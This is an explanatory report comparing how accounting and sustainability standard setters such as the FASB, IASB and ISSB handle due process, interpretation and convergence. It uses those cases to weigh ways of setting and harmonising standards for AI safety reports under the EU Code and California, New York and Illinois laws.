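Anyone can send a comment letter, but a useful one takes days of skilled work, and the people most willing to do it are usually those whose accounts the rule will change. The IFRS Foundation acknowledges that investors can be under-represented among letter writers. Its boards therefore seek out investors' views through surveys and private meetings, and publicly report what they learn.

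The IFRS Foundation's staff paper *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (2019) lists everyone who commented on the Foundation's crypto question. Of the 20 letters, ten came from national accounting bodies, three from securities regulators, three from companies and trade groups, two from accounting firms, one from a university and one from an individual. No investor group wrote, although company accounts exist mainly for investors.

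Under the FASB's rules, the board relies on its own judgement of what is useful rather than counting letters as votes, so a thousand copies of one complaint should carry no more weight than the first. The same principle makes sense for an AI board, because anyone can now use a model to write a thousand differently worded letters in an afternoon.

Comment letters seem more useful for finding faults in a proposal than for changing its direction. More than a quarter of respondents to the FASB's proposal on crypto assets asked the board to cover tokens that give their holders a right to other crypto assets. The board refused because it had not worked out the consequences and a narrower standard would be ready sooner. But when people asked whether the rule would exclude companies that earn new coins by mining them, the board clarified that it generally would not.

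Sometimes feedback does stop a proposal. In November 2024 the FASB considered when a company that swaps an old debt for a new one, with several lenders involved, should treat the old debt as paid off (Deloitte's *FASB Holds November 20 Meeting* (2024)). It published a draft in April 2025 with a 30-day comment period, and in September the board agreed unanimously to finalise the plan (Bloomberg Tax's *Debt Exchange Accounting Plan Nears Finish Line After Board Vote* (2025)). But in March 2026 the board discussed the comments and set the proposal aside until it had considered wider feedback (Deloitte's *FASB Holds March 18 Meeting* (2026)). In August 2026 it started a broader project covering changes to existing debts as well as exchanges.

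It is hard to say how much of this was due to the letters. The FASB also heard from a council that represents private companies, and FASB members and staff had more than 180 meetings and conversations with outsiders about crypto assets. When the 700 letters about stock options arrived in the 1990s, the board also faced a threat from the Senate. A board that rarely changes course after a draft may be ignoring its critics, or it may have listened to them before writing the draft.

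### The FASB's task force for emerging issues

The FASB formed its Emerging Issues Task Force (EITF) in 1984 because due process could be too slow for some new problems. The members were part-time volunteers, many from the large accounting firms. They reached a consensus if no more than three members objected, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Richard C. Adkerson Gallery*, and the SEC had the right to speak at meetings. In its first years the group considered 200 issues and agreed on 131, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Mary Ball Washington*.

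In its early decades, the task force sometimes handled 30 to 40 issues a year, and its decisions took effect immediately after its meetings (Lugo, 2023, *FASB Rolling out New Process Next Year*). The FASB gradually took that power back. It required its own members to ratify each consensus and later put each one out for public comment. By 2023, the task force could work only on issues that the board gave it.

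In 2024 the FASB returned control of the agenda to the task force but limited it to making recommendations by majority vote. *FASB Selects 11 Professionals to Sit on Emerging Issues Task Force* (Bramwell, 2024) lists the new members. Five were senior accountants at audit firms, three worked for companies that prepare accounts (ServiceNow, Citigroup and American Electric Power), and three were analysts who read accounts.

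One question that has completed every step of the new system concerns preferred stock, shares whose owners receive dividends before ordinary shareholders do. Some companies pay these dividends in more preferred shares instead of cash, and there was no rule for valuing dividends paid this way. Suppose a company has sold a million preferred shares at $10 each and owes a quarterly dividend of 1.5%, or 15,000 new shares. If the shares are now worth $14 each, the company could value the dividend at $150,000, using the original price, or at $210,000, using the current price.

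The task force recommended a project on March 25, 2025. The FASB accepted it in April, published a draft in September, and issued the final rule on April 23, 2026. The answer is $150,000, because companies must use the amount stated in the share agreement (Deloitte, *FASB Issues Guidance on Measurement of Paid-in-Kind Dividends on Equity-Classified Preferred Stock*, 2026). The rule becomes compulsory for financial years starting after December 15, 2026. Even this simple question took 13 months to get from recommendation to rule, and it will be about 21 months from the recommendation before the rule starts to bind everyone.

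The task force uses most of its skill to narrow questions, as its work on electricity shows. Companies that run large data centres sign contracts to buy power for up to 20 years. These contracts often count as derivatives, and the buyer must then report changes in their market value as profit or loss. An exception covers buyers who will take the electricity, but they must show that this is probable for the whole term. That can be hard when a data centre is unfinished, because the company can't be sure how much power it will need.

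The task force's agenda committee took up the question in December 2025. Members held a private education session in March and debated the issue in public on June 23, according to Deloitte's *Summary of the June Meeting of the Emerging Issues Task Force* (2026). They considered writing a new exception or splitting each contract into parts, but chose to adjust the existing exception. They offered the board two possible tests. A buyer would have to take either 90% of the contracted power, with certain allowances, or a flat 70%. On August 5 the FASB tentatively chose 70% and told its staff to write a draft (Deloitte's *FASB Holds August 5 Meeting* (2026)). Eight months after the committee took up the question, companies could see the likely rule, but the board had not yet issued it.

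### The international committee, and the objection to it

The IASB's panel, the IFRS Interpretations Committee, can answer a question in two ways. It can write a formal interpretation, which needs the votes of a supermajority of the IASB and fails if more than four committee members object. Or it can publish an agenda decision, in which it declines to recommend any change to the standards, typically because the answer is already in them, and then explains the answer.

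The committee was asked about crypto assets four years before the FASB started its own project. In November 2018 the IASB decided against a crypto project and asked the committee for an agenda decision instead, according to IAS Plus' *Holdings of cryptocurrencies*. In March 2019 the committee tentatively answered that a company that sells cryptocurrency in the ordinary course of business should treat it as inventory, and that any other holder should treat it as an intangible asset. It confirmed this in June, seven months after the IASB's request.

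Only seven of the 20 letters the committee received supported both its reasoning and its plan to finalise the decision. Sixteen asked the IASB to consider writing new requirements, either alongside the decision or instead of it. The IFRS Foundation staff recommended finalising the decision, on the grounds that the existing standards gave investors useful information.

Critics object that an answer every company has to follow is a rule, even if the committee doesn't call it one, and that companies should get the full process before a rule binds them. The complaint grew stronger because some regulators treated agenda decisions as effective immediately, since they do not formally change any standard. Grant Thornton's *IFRS News* (2019) gives the example of a decision published in March 2019 and a company whose financial year ends on 31 March. The company might have had only days to change its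 accounts.

Defenders reply that the committee only explains rules that have already been through due process, and that it asks for comments before finalizing a decision. Without an answer, companies would each pick their own reading and their accounts would stop being comparable. In 2020 the foundation partly addressed the critics' concerns by giving the IASB the power to block an agenda decision if four of its members object, and by confirming that companies are entitled to enough time to change their accounting.

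The reply works when the existing standard contains the answer, but its answer for crypto assets was a poor one. The committee classified bitcoin much as American companies already did, a treatment that nearly 500 people later asked the FASB to revisit. An interpretation panel can tell companies what the rules mean, but fixing bad rules still requires the slow process of setting a standard.

### How Europe wrote its AI code

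The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the closest thing AI has had to a large standard-setting exercise. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. Nearly 1,000 participants joined, including developers, academics, civil society groups and copyright holders. The first full meeting was on September 30, 2024. The chairs published drafts on November 14 and December 19, 2024, and March 11, 2025. They published the final text on July 10, 2025, about ten weeks after the AI Act's target date of May 2.

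Nine months is about half the time the FASB spent on crypto assets, a much narrower subject. The chairs saved time mainly on consultation. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft, 27 on the second (over Christmas) and 19 on the third. That adds up to 60 days, the minimum the FASB suggests for a single draft of a major change. Three quick rounds may well catch more errors than one long one, because readers can see how the drafters responded. But short deadlines favour organisations with staff to spare, because a developer can assign a team of lawyers for two weeks more easily than a university department can.

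Two groups that track lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that developers had received better access. The chairs held separate workshops with model providers, while most other participants sent written comments and asked questions in large online meetings. The workshops were defensible in themselves, because the developers knew which requirements were practical, and the FASB routinely talks to companies privately.

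The Code's process was weaker after the private conversations ended. After the FASB's private conversations, its members still have to argue in public, vote by name and publish their reasons, and anyone can read the letters they received. The Code had no named votes, no printed dissents and no comparable public file of comments. The chairs also published no further draft in the four months between the third draft and the final text. A participant who suspected that a requirement had been weakened at a developer's request had no good way to check. Publishing the comments and a page of reasons for each major change would have taken the chairs a few weeks at most.

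### Does using a model inside the company trigger a report?

Developers often use a new model on their own code and research before they release it. During that time the public has no safety report, although the model may already be able to change important systems. California's law requires the public report when a developer deploys a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. For internal use, large developers send the state a summary of their risk assessments, normally every three months, and the public does not see it.

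Suppose an AI standard setter requires a safety report "before a model enters use" but doesn't define "use". Larch, the hypothetical developer from the earlier example, finishes a model on March 1 and gives it to 40 people for testing. On April 1 it lets 2,000 engineers use the model for everyday work, including changes to the company's code. It releases the model on June 15. Larch thinks its report is due in June, but a rival that reported earlier in the same situation thinks that is unfair.

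A task force would start by setting out the alternatives, as the EITF did with electricity. If "use" means release, the report is due on June 15, and the public learns nothing during eleven weeks of heavy internal use. If any use counts, the report is due on March 1, before the tests it is supposed to describe. A definition between these two could set a limit on the number of staff using the model. That would be easy to check, but one engineer can run thousands of copies of a model, so a headcount would not show how much it is used. A better definition is that use begins when the model does work other than being tested and can change the company's systems. Under that definition, Larch's report is due on April 1.

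The task force would then need examples for the hard cases. For example, if testers give the model real programming jobs and the company keeps the code, that is probably no longer testing, because the company is relying on the work. The task force could also recommend a short notice on April 1 and a full report at release, which would suit a developer that has good reason not to reveal an unreleased model's abilities.

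This works only because the imagined rule is vague. A task force applying California's definition could decide whether a contractor counts as a third party, but it could not count Larch's own engineers as third parties, just as the IFRS committee could not require companies to report bitcoin at market value. Only the legislature, or a board with the authority to require more than the law does, could make that change.

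Speed is the other difficulty, because none of the existing routes comes close to the ten weeks or so between Anthropic's recent releases.

| Route | Example | Time taken | Ten-week releases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda decision | IFRS committee on cryptocurrencies | 7 months | 3 |
| Expert drafting with short consultations | EU Code of Practice | 9 months | 4 |
| Task force, then board | FASB on dividends paid in shares | 13 months from recommendation | 5 or 6 |
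| Full standard, fast | FASB on crypto assets | About 18 months | About 8 |
| Full standard, slow | FASB on interim reporting | Over 11 years | About 60 |

An AI task force could go faster if its answers took effect provisionally. Staff could write up a question in two weeks, and the members could debate it in public and publish a tentative answer in the third week. After 14 days of comments, the members could settle the wording in the sixth week and give the board a week to object. Developers would have their answer in about seven weeks. The answer would lapse after a year unless the board had adopted it through the full process, so a mistake could not become permanent without full review.

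Under the EITF's original voting rule, four objections were enough to prevent a consensus. If a panel for AI safety reports used the same rule and five developers each had a seat, any four of them could block an answer they disliked. A simple majority rule on an 11-member panel would prevent this, because the other six members could outvote the five developers.

Developers would object that they might have to change their procedures for a provisional answer and then change them back. That objection is reasonable for rules on how to measure something, because a change could mean rerunning months of tests, so the task force should leave those rules to the board. A rule on when to file is much easier to reverse. If the board later decided that Larch should have waited until June, the only consequence would be that its report came out eleven weeks early.

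## Merging competing voluntary frameworks: how the ISSB was formed

A new standard setter can save time by taking over rules that companies already use, as the IFRS Foundation's sustainability board, the ISSB, did. The foundation announced the board in November 2021, absorbed two older rule-writing bodies within nine months, and issued two standards in June 2023 that drew heavily on existing text. AI developers also face several overlapping voluntary schemes, so an AI standard setter could begin by merging them.

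### Five ways to report on climate

By 2020 a company that wanted to report on climate change could choose among several voluntary frameworks, each with its own readers and measures. Most drew on the same three categories of greenhouse gas emissions. Scope 1 emissions come from the company's own equipment, such as backup generators. Scope 2 emissions come from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 emissions come from the rest of its value chain, such as the factories that make its servers.

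The table shows roughly what five frameworks asked of an internet company with large data centres.

| Framework | Main readers | Climate information |
|---|---|---|
| Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) | Anyone the company affects | Scope 1, 2 and 3 emissions in tonnes, and cuts achieved |
| Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB) | Investors | Energy used, with the shares from the grid and from renewable sources |
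| Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) | Investors, lenders and insurers | Emissions, and how the business would fare under different amounts of warming |
| Climate Disclosure Standards Board (CDSB) | Investors | Environmental policies, risks and results, inside the annual report |
| Integrated Reporting Framework | Investors | An account of how natural resources affect the company's value, with no set measures |

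Suppose one company followed SASB and reported using a billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in a year, while a competitor followed GRI and reported its emissions. The first company's electricity would produce 400,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, but close to none if it came from hydroelectric dams. An investor would have to find out where the electricity came from before comparing the two companies. The IFRS Foundation (2021) credited the voluntary frameworks with encouraging innovation but said that having so many had raised costs for investors, companies and regulators.

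### How the bodies merged

The IFRS Foundation began consulting in October 2020 on whether to set up a sustainability board, according to ESG Today's *IFRS Foundation Announces Official Launch of International Sustainability Standards Board*. Some existing bodies were already combining, with SASB and the council behind the Integrated Reporting Framework merging to form the Value Reporting Foundation.

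In March 2021, before it had decided to create the ISSB, the IFRS Foundation formed a working group to do preparatory work for the board (IAS Plus' *IFRS Foundation creates new sustainability standards board* (2021)). The group included people from the CDSB, the TCFD, the Value Reporting Foundation, the World Economic Forum and the IASB. In six months they combined their organisations' texts into two prototypes, one on climate and one on sustainability reporting in general. The foundation published both on November 3, 2021, the day it announced the ISSB at the UN climate summit in Glasgow.

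The CDSB closed in January 2022, and its staff and core intellectual property moved to the IFRS Foundation (2022). The Value Reporting Foundation followed in August, two months behind schedule. The TCFD wound down in 2023. Companies could keep reporting under the old frameworks until the ISSB replaced them.

The trustees reused existing text because regulators wanted standards quickly and respondents to the consultation had asked them to build on earlier work. Reuse also lowered costs for companies, many of which were already collecting the data. The prototypes saved drafting time, but due process still required the ISSB to consult on them, and the final standards came out 19 months after the announcement.

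Accounting Today's *IFRS Foundation forms International Sustainability Standards Board, consolidates VRF and CDSB* reported that the main pressure to merge came from investors and from securities regulators in the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO). Securities regulators could require companies to use a common standard, which the voluntary bodies could not do. A body that refused to join risked writing guidance that regulators would ignore. The IFRS Foundation also had a record of writing widely used accounting standards, which the other bodies lacked.

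### Why the Global Reporting Initiative stayed separate

GRI (2021) welcomed the ISSB but did not join it, mainly because the two bodies disagree about which information is material, meaning important enough to report. The ISSB uses financial materiality, so a company reports what could affect its own cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital. GRI uses impact materiality, so a company reports its most significant effects on people, the economy and the environment.

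If a data centre uses so much groundwater that the wells on neighbouring farms run dry, the company should report this significant effect under GRI's standards. Under the ISSB's, it has to report the problem only if it could affect the company's prospects, for instance through a lawsuit or a lost permit. If GRI had merged into a board that writes standards for investors, the farmers could have lost the standard that covers harm to them.

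The ISSB's and GRI's standards still overlap. A company can measure its emissions once, using the Greenhouse Gas Protocol method, and meet the corresponding requirements of both, according to ESG Today's *IFRS, GRI Expand Collaboration to Align Sustainability Reporting Standards*. The two bodies agreed to coordinate in 2022 and expanded their work on common disclosures in May 2026. GRI says that 80% of companies reporting under the ISSB's standards also refer to its own (Sustainability Online's *GRI calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026)). GRI has an interest in showing that companies need both, but the figure suggests that separate bodies with shared measures can coexist.

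### The two standards and later changes

IFRS S1 requires a company to disclose every sustainability-related risk or opportunity that could reasonably be expected to affect its prospects. IFRS S2 adds climate disclosures, including emissions in all three scopes and how the business would cope in different climate scenarios. Both follow the TCFD's four headings: governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. The ISSB has also produced a digital taxonomy for tagging these disclosures.

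The ISSB kept SASB's standards for 77 industries but doesn't require companies to apply them. Companies only have to consider them when deciding what to report under S1, according to the IFRS Foundation's *Update on ISSB technical activities* (2026). This let the board keep a large body of detailed work without first checking every measure in it.

The standards took effect for financial years starting in 2024 or later, in countries that adopt them. In the first year, companies may leave out Scope 3 emissions and report only on climate. In December 2025 the board relaxed S2 to let financial companies leave out some emissions connected with derivatives and insurance.

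Companies have found it harder to supply numbers than descriptions. CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data through questionnaires, analysed 10,413 company disclosures from 2025. It found that 88% of the companies answered every governance question that matched S2, but only 31% answered every question on climate metrics. All of these companies chose to respond to CDP, so the figures for companies in general are probably lower.

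The ISSB is now drawing on another voluntary framework, from the Taskforce on Nature-related Financial Disclosures, to develop guidance on nature reporting. The taskforce has agreed to finish its current technical work and then pause. This time the ISSB has proposed an optional practice statement, so countries still bringing in S1 and S2 won't have to change their laws again. The draft was out for comment by late October 2026, according to ISCA's *SR News*.

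### How many countries have adopted the standards

In the IFRS Foundation's *Jurisdictional Readiness Assessment Guide* (2026), "adoption or other use" covers everything from applying the standards directly to writing local rules informed by them. In June 2025 the foundation described the progress of 36 jurisdictions but had full profiles for only 17. Fourteen of the 17 aimed for full adoption, two for climate reporting only and one for selected parts, according to XBRL International's *Global adoption map shows ISSB Standards gaining ground* (2025).

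Counts of adopting jurisdictions in 2026 differ. S&P Global's *Where does the world stand on ISSB adoption?* (2026) found that 35 jurisdictions had adopted the standards by July 22 and another 11 planned to. Deloitte's *Adoption of IFRS Sustainability Disclosure Standards by jurisdiction* (2026), updated July 13, lists 25 adopters. Part of the gap is probably because S&P Global includes voluntary adoption, while Deloitte has a separate category for jurisdictions that have issued standards without making them fully compulsory.

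| Position in mid-2026 | Examples |
|---|---|
| Both standards adopted, with compulsory reporting | Malaysia (from 2025), Chile (from 2026), Nigeria (from 2028) |
| Climate information first | Singapore, Jordan |
| Comply, or explain why not | Brazil |
| Local standards issued, no compulsory date yet | Canada, China |
| Announced or under consultation | Kenya, New Zealand |

Countries can change their reporting requirements even after adopting the standards. Brazil, an early adopter, dropped compulsory reporting for listed companies in June 2026, before the first compulsory reports were due. In July, South Korea decided to include more companies when its requirement starts in 2028, lowering the asset threshold for listed companies from the planned 30 trillion won to 10 trillion.

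Countries also alter the content. Australia removed references to industry-specific climate metrics, and China added coverage of a company's effects on people and the environment, according to TriplePundit's *Support for Global Sustainability Reporting Standards is Growing* (2026). The European Union has its own standards, which also cover both financial topics and these effects. In April 2026, EU regulators proposed closer alignment with the ISSB but dropped the idea within weeks, after French business groups and others warned that it could give financial topics more weight than those effects.

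The United States has not adopted the ISSB's standards. The SEC passed its own climate disclosure rules in March 2024, but lawsuits stopped them from taking effect. In May 2026 it proposed to rescind them, calling them "overly burdensome and costly" and beyond its legal authority. California requires large companies to report Scope 1 and 2 emissions from November 2026. A second state law, on climate-related financial risk, would let them use S2 as their framework, but a federal appeals court suspended its enforcement in November 2025, as BDO (2026) reported.

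### What an AI merger would start from

AI has a similar mix of voluntary schemes. The broadest international one is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 governments started in 2023. They agreed on a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that October. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire in which developers explain how they follow the code. It covers seven areas:

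- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and information security
- transparency about advanced AI systems
- company governance and incident management
- ways to identify AI-generated content
- research on safety and social risks
- using AI to benefit people and the world

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first companies to take part. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them. Because the questions are open-ended, a developer can truthfully answer that it tests models for dangerous capabilities and leave out the scores.

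| Scheme | Who wrote it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima Process framework | G7 and OECD | A company's safety practices |
| Frontier Model Forum guidance | An industry body of leading developers | Safety frameworks and methods for testing models |
| EU Code of Practice | Experts appointed by the European Commission | A company's safety framework and its reports on individual models |
| STREAM | Researchers, with outside advisers | Reports of chemical and biological tests |
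| Partnership on AI draft | A non-profit organisation | A company's AI-related impacts, risks and opportunities |

All of these except STREAM deal with how a company identifies and manages AI risks, so a working group could probably merge that part within months, as the ISSB's working group did with its prototypes. None of them sets how many attempts or which tools a model gets in a test, so an AI board could merge every existing scheme and still be unable to compare the scores of the hypothetical developers Larch and Osprey. The ISSB had an advantage because the Greenhouse Gas Protocol already specified how companies should count emissions.

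The ISSB also merged bodies that already wrote for the same readers. A merger of AI reporting frameworks should likewise begin with STREAM, the Frontier Model Forum's testing guidance and the EU Code's requirements for model reports, since all three help experts assess particular models. The Hiroshima framework could stay separate, as GRI did, and use the merged framework's definitions.

No group of regulators is pushing to merge AI safety reporting frameworks the way IOSCO pushed for the ISSB. The EU's AI Office and California could create some pressure by agreeing to accept the same report, since developers would then save work by supporting one format.

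### The case against a new AI standard

Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft and other technology companies founded in 2016, takes a different approach in its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (July 2026). In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, it argues that companies can improve what they report about AI without a new standard, if they get better guidance on using existing ones. None of the ISSB, GRI or European standards has a section devoted to AI, but all of them require companies to report material information, which can include information about AI.

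The draft uses much the same four headings as the ISSB. It suggests that a company explain who on its board oversees AI, how much revenue comes from high-risk uses such as law enforcement, and how its contracts divide liability with suppliers and customers. It also covers effects on workers, human rights and the environment. The information describes the company as a whole and is intended mainly for investors.

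The Partnership on AI had good reason to think guidance would help. Its *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025) reviewed reports from 25 technology companies and 25 other large companies and found that 84% mentioned the risk of breaking laws or facing liability over technology, but only 6% discussed effects on global or national security. Companies often listed risks such as bias without saying how likely or severe they were, and almost none gave figures for AI's effects on people and society.

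Guidance could fix many of those omissions faster than a new standard could. It is less likely to make the figures comparable, because the draft lets companies choose their own metrics. One bank could report the number of AI errors that harmed customers, and another the share of its AI systems that had passed an audit. Both would be following the draft, but readers couldn't tell from those figures which bank used AI more safely.

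An existing standard setter may write more specific rules anyway. In July 2026 all 12 ISSB members voted to revise the six SASB standards for technology and communications (IFRS Foundation, *ISSB Update*, 2026). The staff had cited the spread of AI as one reason to do so, and noted that 20 companies, 16 of them American, account for 74% of the sector's value in a major global share index (IFRS Foundation, *Priorities for the next phase of SASB enhancements*, 2026). The revised standards could give investors common AI metrics, although S1 would still not require companies to use them.

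The Partnership's argument does not settle whether safety reports on individual models need a standard. The Partnership treats system cards as a separate tool, mainly for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers. Its 2025 review found that company reports sometimes mentioned system cards but did not include their findings. The review left open whether company reports should include them.

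Annual company reports would be a poor substitute for system cards because developers release new models several times a year. Financial materiality could also leave out serious dangers. For example, a developer might lose no money if its model helped someone start an epidemic and nobody could trace the attack to the model. Impact materiality would cover that danger, but the developer would still decide which tests to report and how to run them.

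## Agreeing on one set of rules across countries

The bodies that merged into the ISSB had no legal power, so companies could switch to the ISSB's standards without breaking any law. Combining rules is harder when they already bind companies. The FASB and the IASB spent more than a decade trying to bring their accounting rules together. They agreed on revenue, partly agreed on leases, and failed to agree on loan losses. AI developers face a smaller version of this problem, because three American states and the European Union each have their own requirements for safety reports.

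### Convergence between the FASB and the IASB

The two boards met in Norwalk, Connecticut, on September 18, 2002. In *The Norwalk Agreement* (2002), they pledged to make their existing standards "fully compatible" as soon as practicable and to coordinate future work to keep them compatible. According to the Journal of Accountancy, people generally took this to mean that a company following US rules would also comply with the international ones, even if the wording differed. The timing looked good because, according to World Accounting Report, the EU had just decided to make listed groups use the IASB's standards from 2005, and the SEC was considering whether to let American companies use them too.

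The boards began by removing individual differences between their standards, but aligning two poor rules would have achieved little. In *A Roadmap for Convergence between IFRSs and US GAAP* (2006), they agreed to write a new common standard wherever both existing ones needed major improvement. They listed 11 areas for joint work, including revenue, leases and financial instruments, and admitted they could not finish many of them by 2008.

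In the 2006 memorandum, the boards also hoped to remove the need for foreign companies listed in New York to publish a reconciliation showing what their profit would have been under US rules. Their target was 2009, a year later than first planned, according to Accounting Today's *FASB, IASB Sign Another Agreement on Road to Convergence*. In November 2007 the SEC dropped the requirement early for companies that used the standards exactly as the IASB had issued them. This was a success for the programme, but it also removed one of the strongest reasons to finish it.

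In 2008 the SEC proposed, but never adopted, a plan that could have moved American companies to the international standards from 2014. Its staff studied the idea and published a final report in July 2012 that made no recommendation. The staff found little American support for adopting the IASB's standards outright. They pointed to gaps in the standards in areas such as insurance and mining, to countries that applied the same standard differently, and to the cost of rewriting laws and contracts that refer to US rules.

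In 2013 the IASB set up a forum of 12 standard setters from around the world and gave the FASB one seat, which ended the FASB's special status. The two boards completed their remaining big projects by 2016 and did not start another joint programme.

### Revenue and leases

The boards issued almost identical revenue standards in May 2014. Neither much wanted to keep its existing rules. American companies had well over a hundred pieces of industry-specific guidance, which could treat similar contracts differently, while the international standards gave little guidance on contracts that bundle several products.

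Even when two standards use the same word, they can produce different results. Under both international and American standards, a company records revenue from a contract only if the customer will probably pay. "Probable" means more likely than not in the international standards, but accountants usually read the American definition as a chance of at least 75%. If a customer has a 60% chance of paying, a company could record the revenue under the international standard but not the American one.

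The IASB and the FASB agreed that companies should not be able to rent shops and aircraft for years without showing the obligation as a debt. Under the standards both boards issued in 2016, companies must show most leases on their balance sheets. But the boards disagreed about how companies should report the yearly cost. The IASB treats nearly every lease as a purchase on credit, while the FASB lets companies report an ordinary property lease as rent.

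Suppose a company rents a shop for $100,000 a year for five years, pays at the end of each year and could borrow at 6%. The lease goes onto the balance sheet at about $421,000 under either rule. A company using the American rule reports a cost of $100,000 every year. One using the international rule reports about $109,500 in the first year and $89,900 in the last, because interest is highest when the debt is largest, but the five-year total is the same. Many American companies and investors had told the FASB that a shop lease is not really a loan, and that changing how the yearly cost is reported would be expensive and give them little useful information.

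### One loan, two allowances

Banks set aside an allowance for loans that borrowers may not repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, both boards made banks wait for evidence of a loss before recording it, and critics said banks had recorded too little of their losses, and too late. Both boards therefore wanted banks to record expected losses earlier.

In a simplified example, a bank makes a five-year loan of $1 million. The borrower has a 1% chance of defaulting each year, and the bank would lose 40% of the loan, or $400,000, in a default. The example ignores repayments and discounting.

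Under the IASB's rule, the bank starts with the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months:

1% × $400,000 = $4,000

Under the FASB's rule, it counts the whole life of the loan. The chance of a default at some point in five years is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%:

4.9% × $400,000 ≈ $19,600

A bank with 10,000 such loans would set aside $40 million under one rule and $196 million under the other.

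The gap closes if the borrower's risk of default rises significantly, because the IASB's rule then switches to lifetime losses. If the yearly chance of default rises to 3% after the first year, both rules require a reserve of about $45,900 for the remaining four years. The bank using the international rule has to raise its reserve from $4,000 all at once. The American bank would already have held about $15,800, so its increase is smaller.

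The IASB argued that lenders charge riskier borrowers more interest, so a bank that records five years of expected losses on the first day makes a sound loan look like a bad one. The FASB answered that investors want to see all the losses the bank expects, and that banks would disagree about when a risk had risen "significantly". I find the IASB's argument about profit stronger, but the FASB's rule makes it harder for a bank to delay reporting losses.

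The boards had worked on a joint model in 2011. American commenters told the FASB that it was hard to understand, apply and audit. Some also feared it would let banks set aside less for losses on healthy loans than they already did. The FASB dropped the joint model in 2012, and each board then issued its own rule, the IASB in 2014 and the FASB in 2016.

Because the SEC no longer requires a reconciliation, an investor in New York may see a foreign bank report $4,000 and an American bank report $19,600 for identical loans. An investor who knows the length of the loan, the default rate and the loss rate can calculate either figure. Regulators can therefore agree to require the inputs even when they can't agree on the final number.

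### How the EU keeps control

Under the EU's 2002 regulation, a new international standard from the IASB binds European companies only after the EU endorses it. An advisory group, EFRAG, studies the standard and advises the European Commission, which drafts a legal text. A committee of national governments votes on the draft, and the European Parliament and the Council of the EU can then object. The standard must meet tests such as giving a fair picture of a company and serving the European public good. The EU took more than two years to endorse the loan-loss standard.

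The EU can also leave out part of a standard, which accountants call a carve-out. In 2004 it made two carve-outs from the IASB's standard on financial instruments.

The longer-lasting carve-out concerned current accounts. Customers can withdraw this money at any time, but most of it stays in the bank for years. Banks use contracts called swaps to protect themselves against changes in interest rates on this money. The IASB's rule made it hard to match the swaps with the deposits, so a bank's reported profit could swing even when its real position was stable. Continental banks, especially French ones, objected, and the EU removed the passages that caused the problem.

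The other carve-out stopped companies from reporting any debt they chose at market value. Regulators worried that a company in trouble could report a gain when the market value of its own debt fell. The IASB narrowed the option in 2005, and the EU then accepted the narrower version. The deposit carve-out remains, although few banks use it.

Carve-outs create extra work for companies. The SEC's 2007 decision covered only the IASB's own text, so after a short transition, a bank that used the European version had to resume reconciling its accounts to US rules. The threat of a carve-out can also change the standard for everyone. In October 2008, under pressure from the EU, the IASB skipped public consultation and let banks stop reporting some investments at market prices.

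### Three kinds of agreement

Regulators can harmonise their rules by adopting the same text everywhere, as the FASB and the IASB nearly did for revenue recognition. This helps readers most, but it requires at least one regulator to give up its own rule, and the countries' rules can diverge again later.

Under mutual recognition, each regulator keeps its own rules and accepts reports written under the other's. The SEC accepts accounts prepared under international standards from foreign companies, and the EU has accepted accounts prepared under US standards from American companies. Companies save the cost of a second report, but readers still have to compare reports written under different rules.

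Regulators can also share a baseline and add local requirements, as many countries do with the ISSB's standards. The shared part stays comparable as long as countries only add to it. Carve-outs do more damage because they remove shared requirements. For AI safety reports, a shared baseline looks like the most realistic choice, because legislators can add what local voters want without renegotiating the shared part.

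### Four sets of requirements for safety reports

California's law took effect on January 1, 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025)). New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)), and Illinois's governor signed a similar law on July 6. Both take effect on January 1, 2027. The EU's Code of Practice is optional, but the EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later (Future of Life Institute, *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

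| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train a covered model | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Generally 10²⁵ or more |
| Trigger | New or substantially modified model | Same | Same | New model, with later updates |
| Report due | By release | By release | By release | By release, with a short extension in some cases |
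| Main reader | Public | Public | Public | EU's AI Office |
| Format | Any | Any | Risk summaries must be machine-readable | Any |
| Outside check | Report any use of outside evaluators | Same | Same, plus a yearly audit from 2028 | Outside evaluators, with exceptions |

Law firms disagree about how well the state laws fit together. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common regulatory model, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork. The common model is the better description of the reports themselves, because New York and Illinois copied California's list of required contents almost word for word. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer to list basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers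 with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their safety frameworks.

They also copied the definition of catastrophic risk. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised cyberattacks and other crimes, or a model that escapes control.

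Laws can differ even when one copies text from another. In California and New York, a developer doesn't trigger a report by giving a model to outsiders mainly to develop or evaluate it. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds "researching" to that exception. If a developer lends an unreleased model to a university to study, but not to evaluate for the company, the report might be due immediately in California and New York but not in Illinois.

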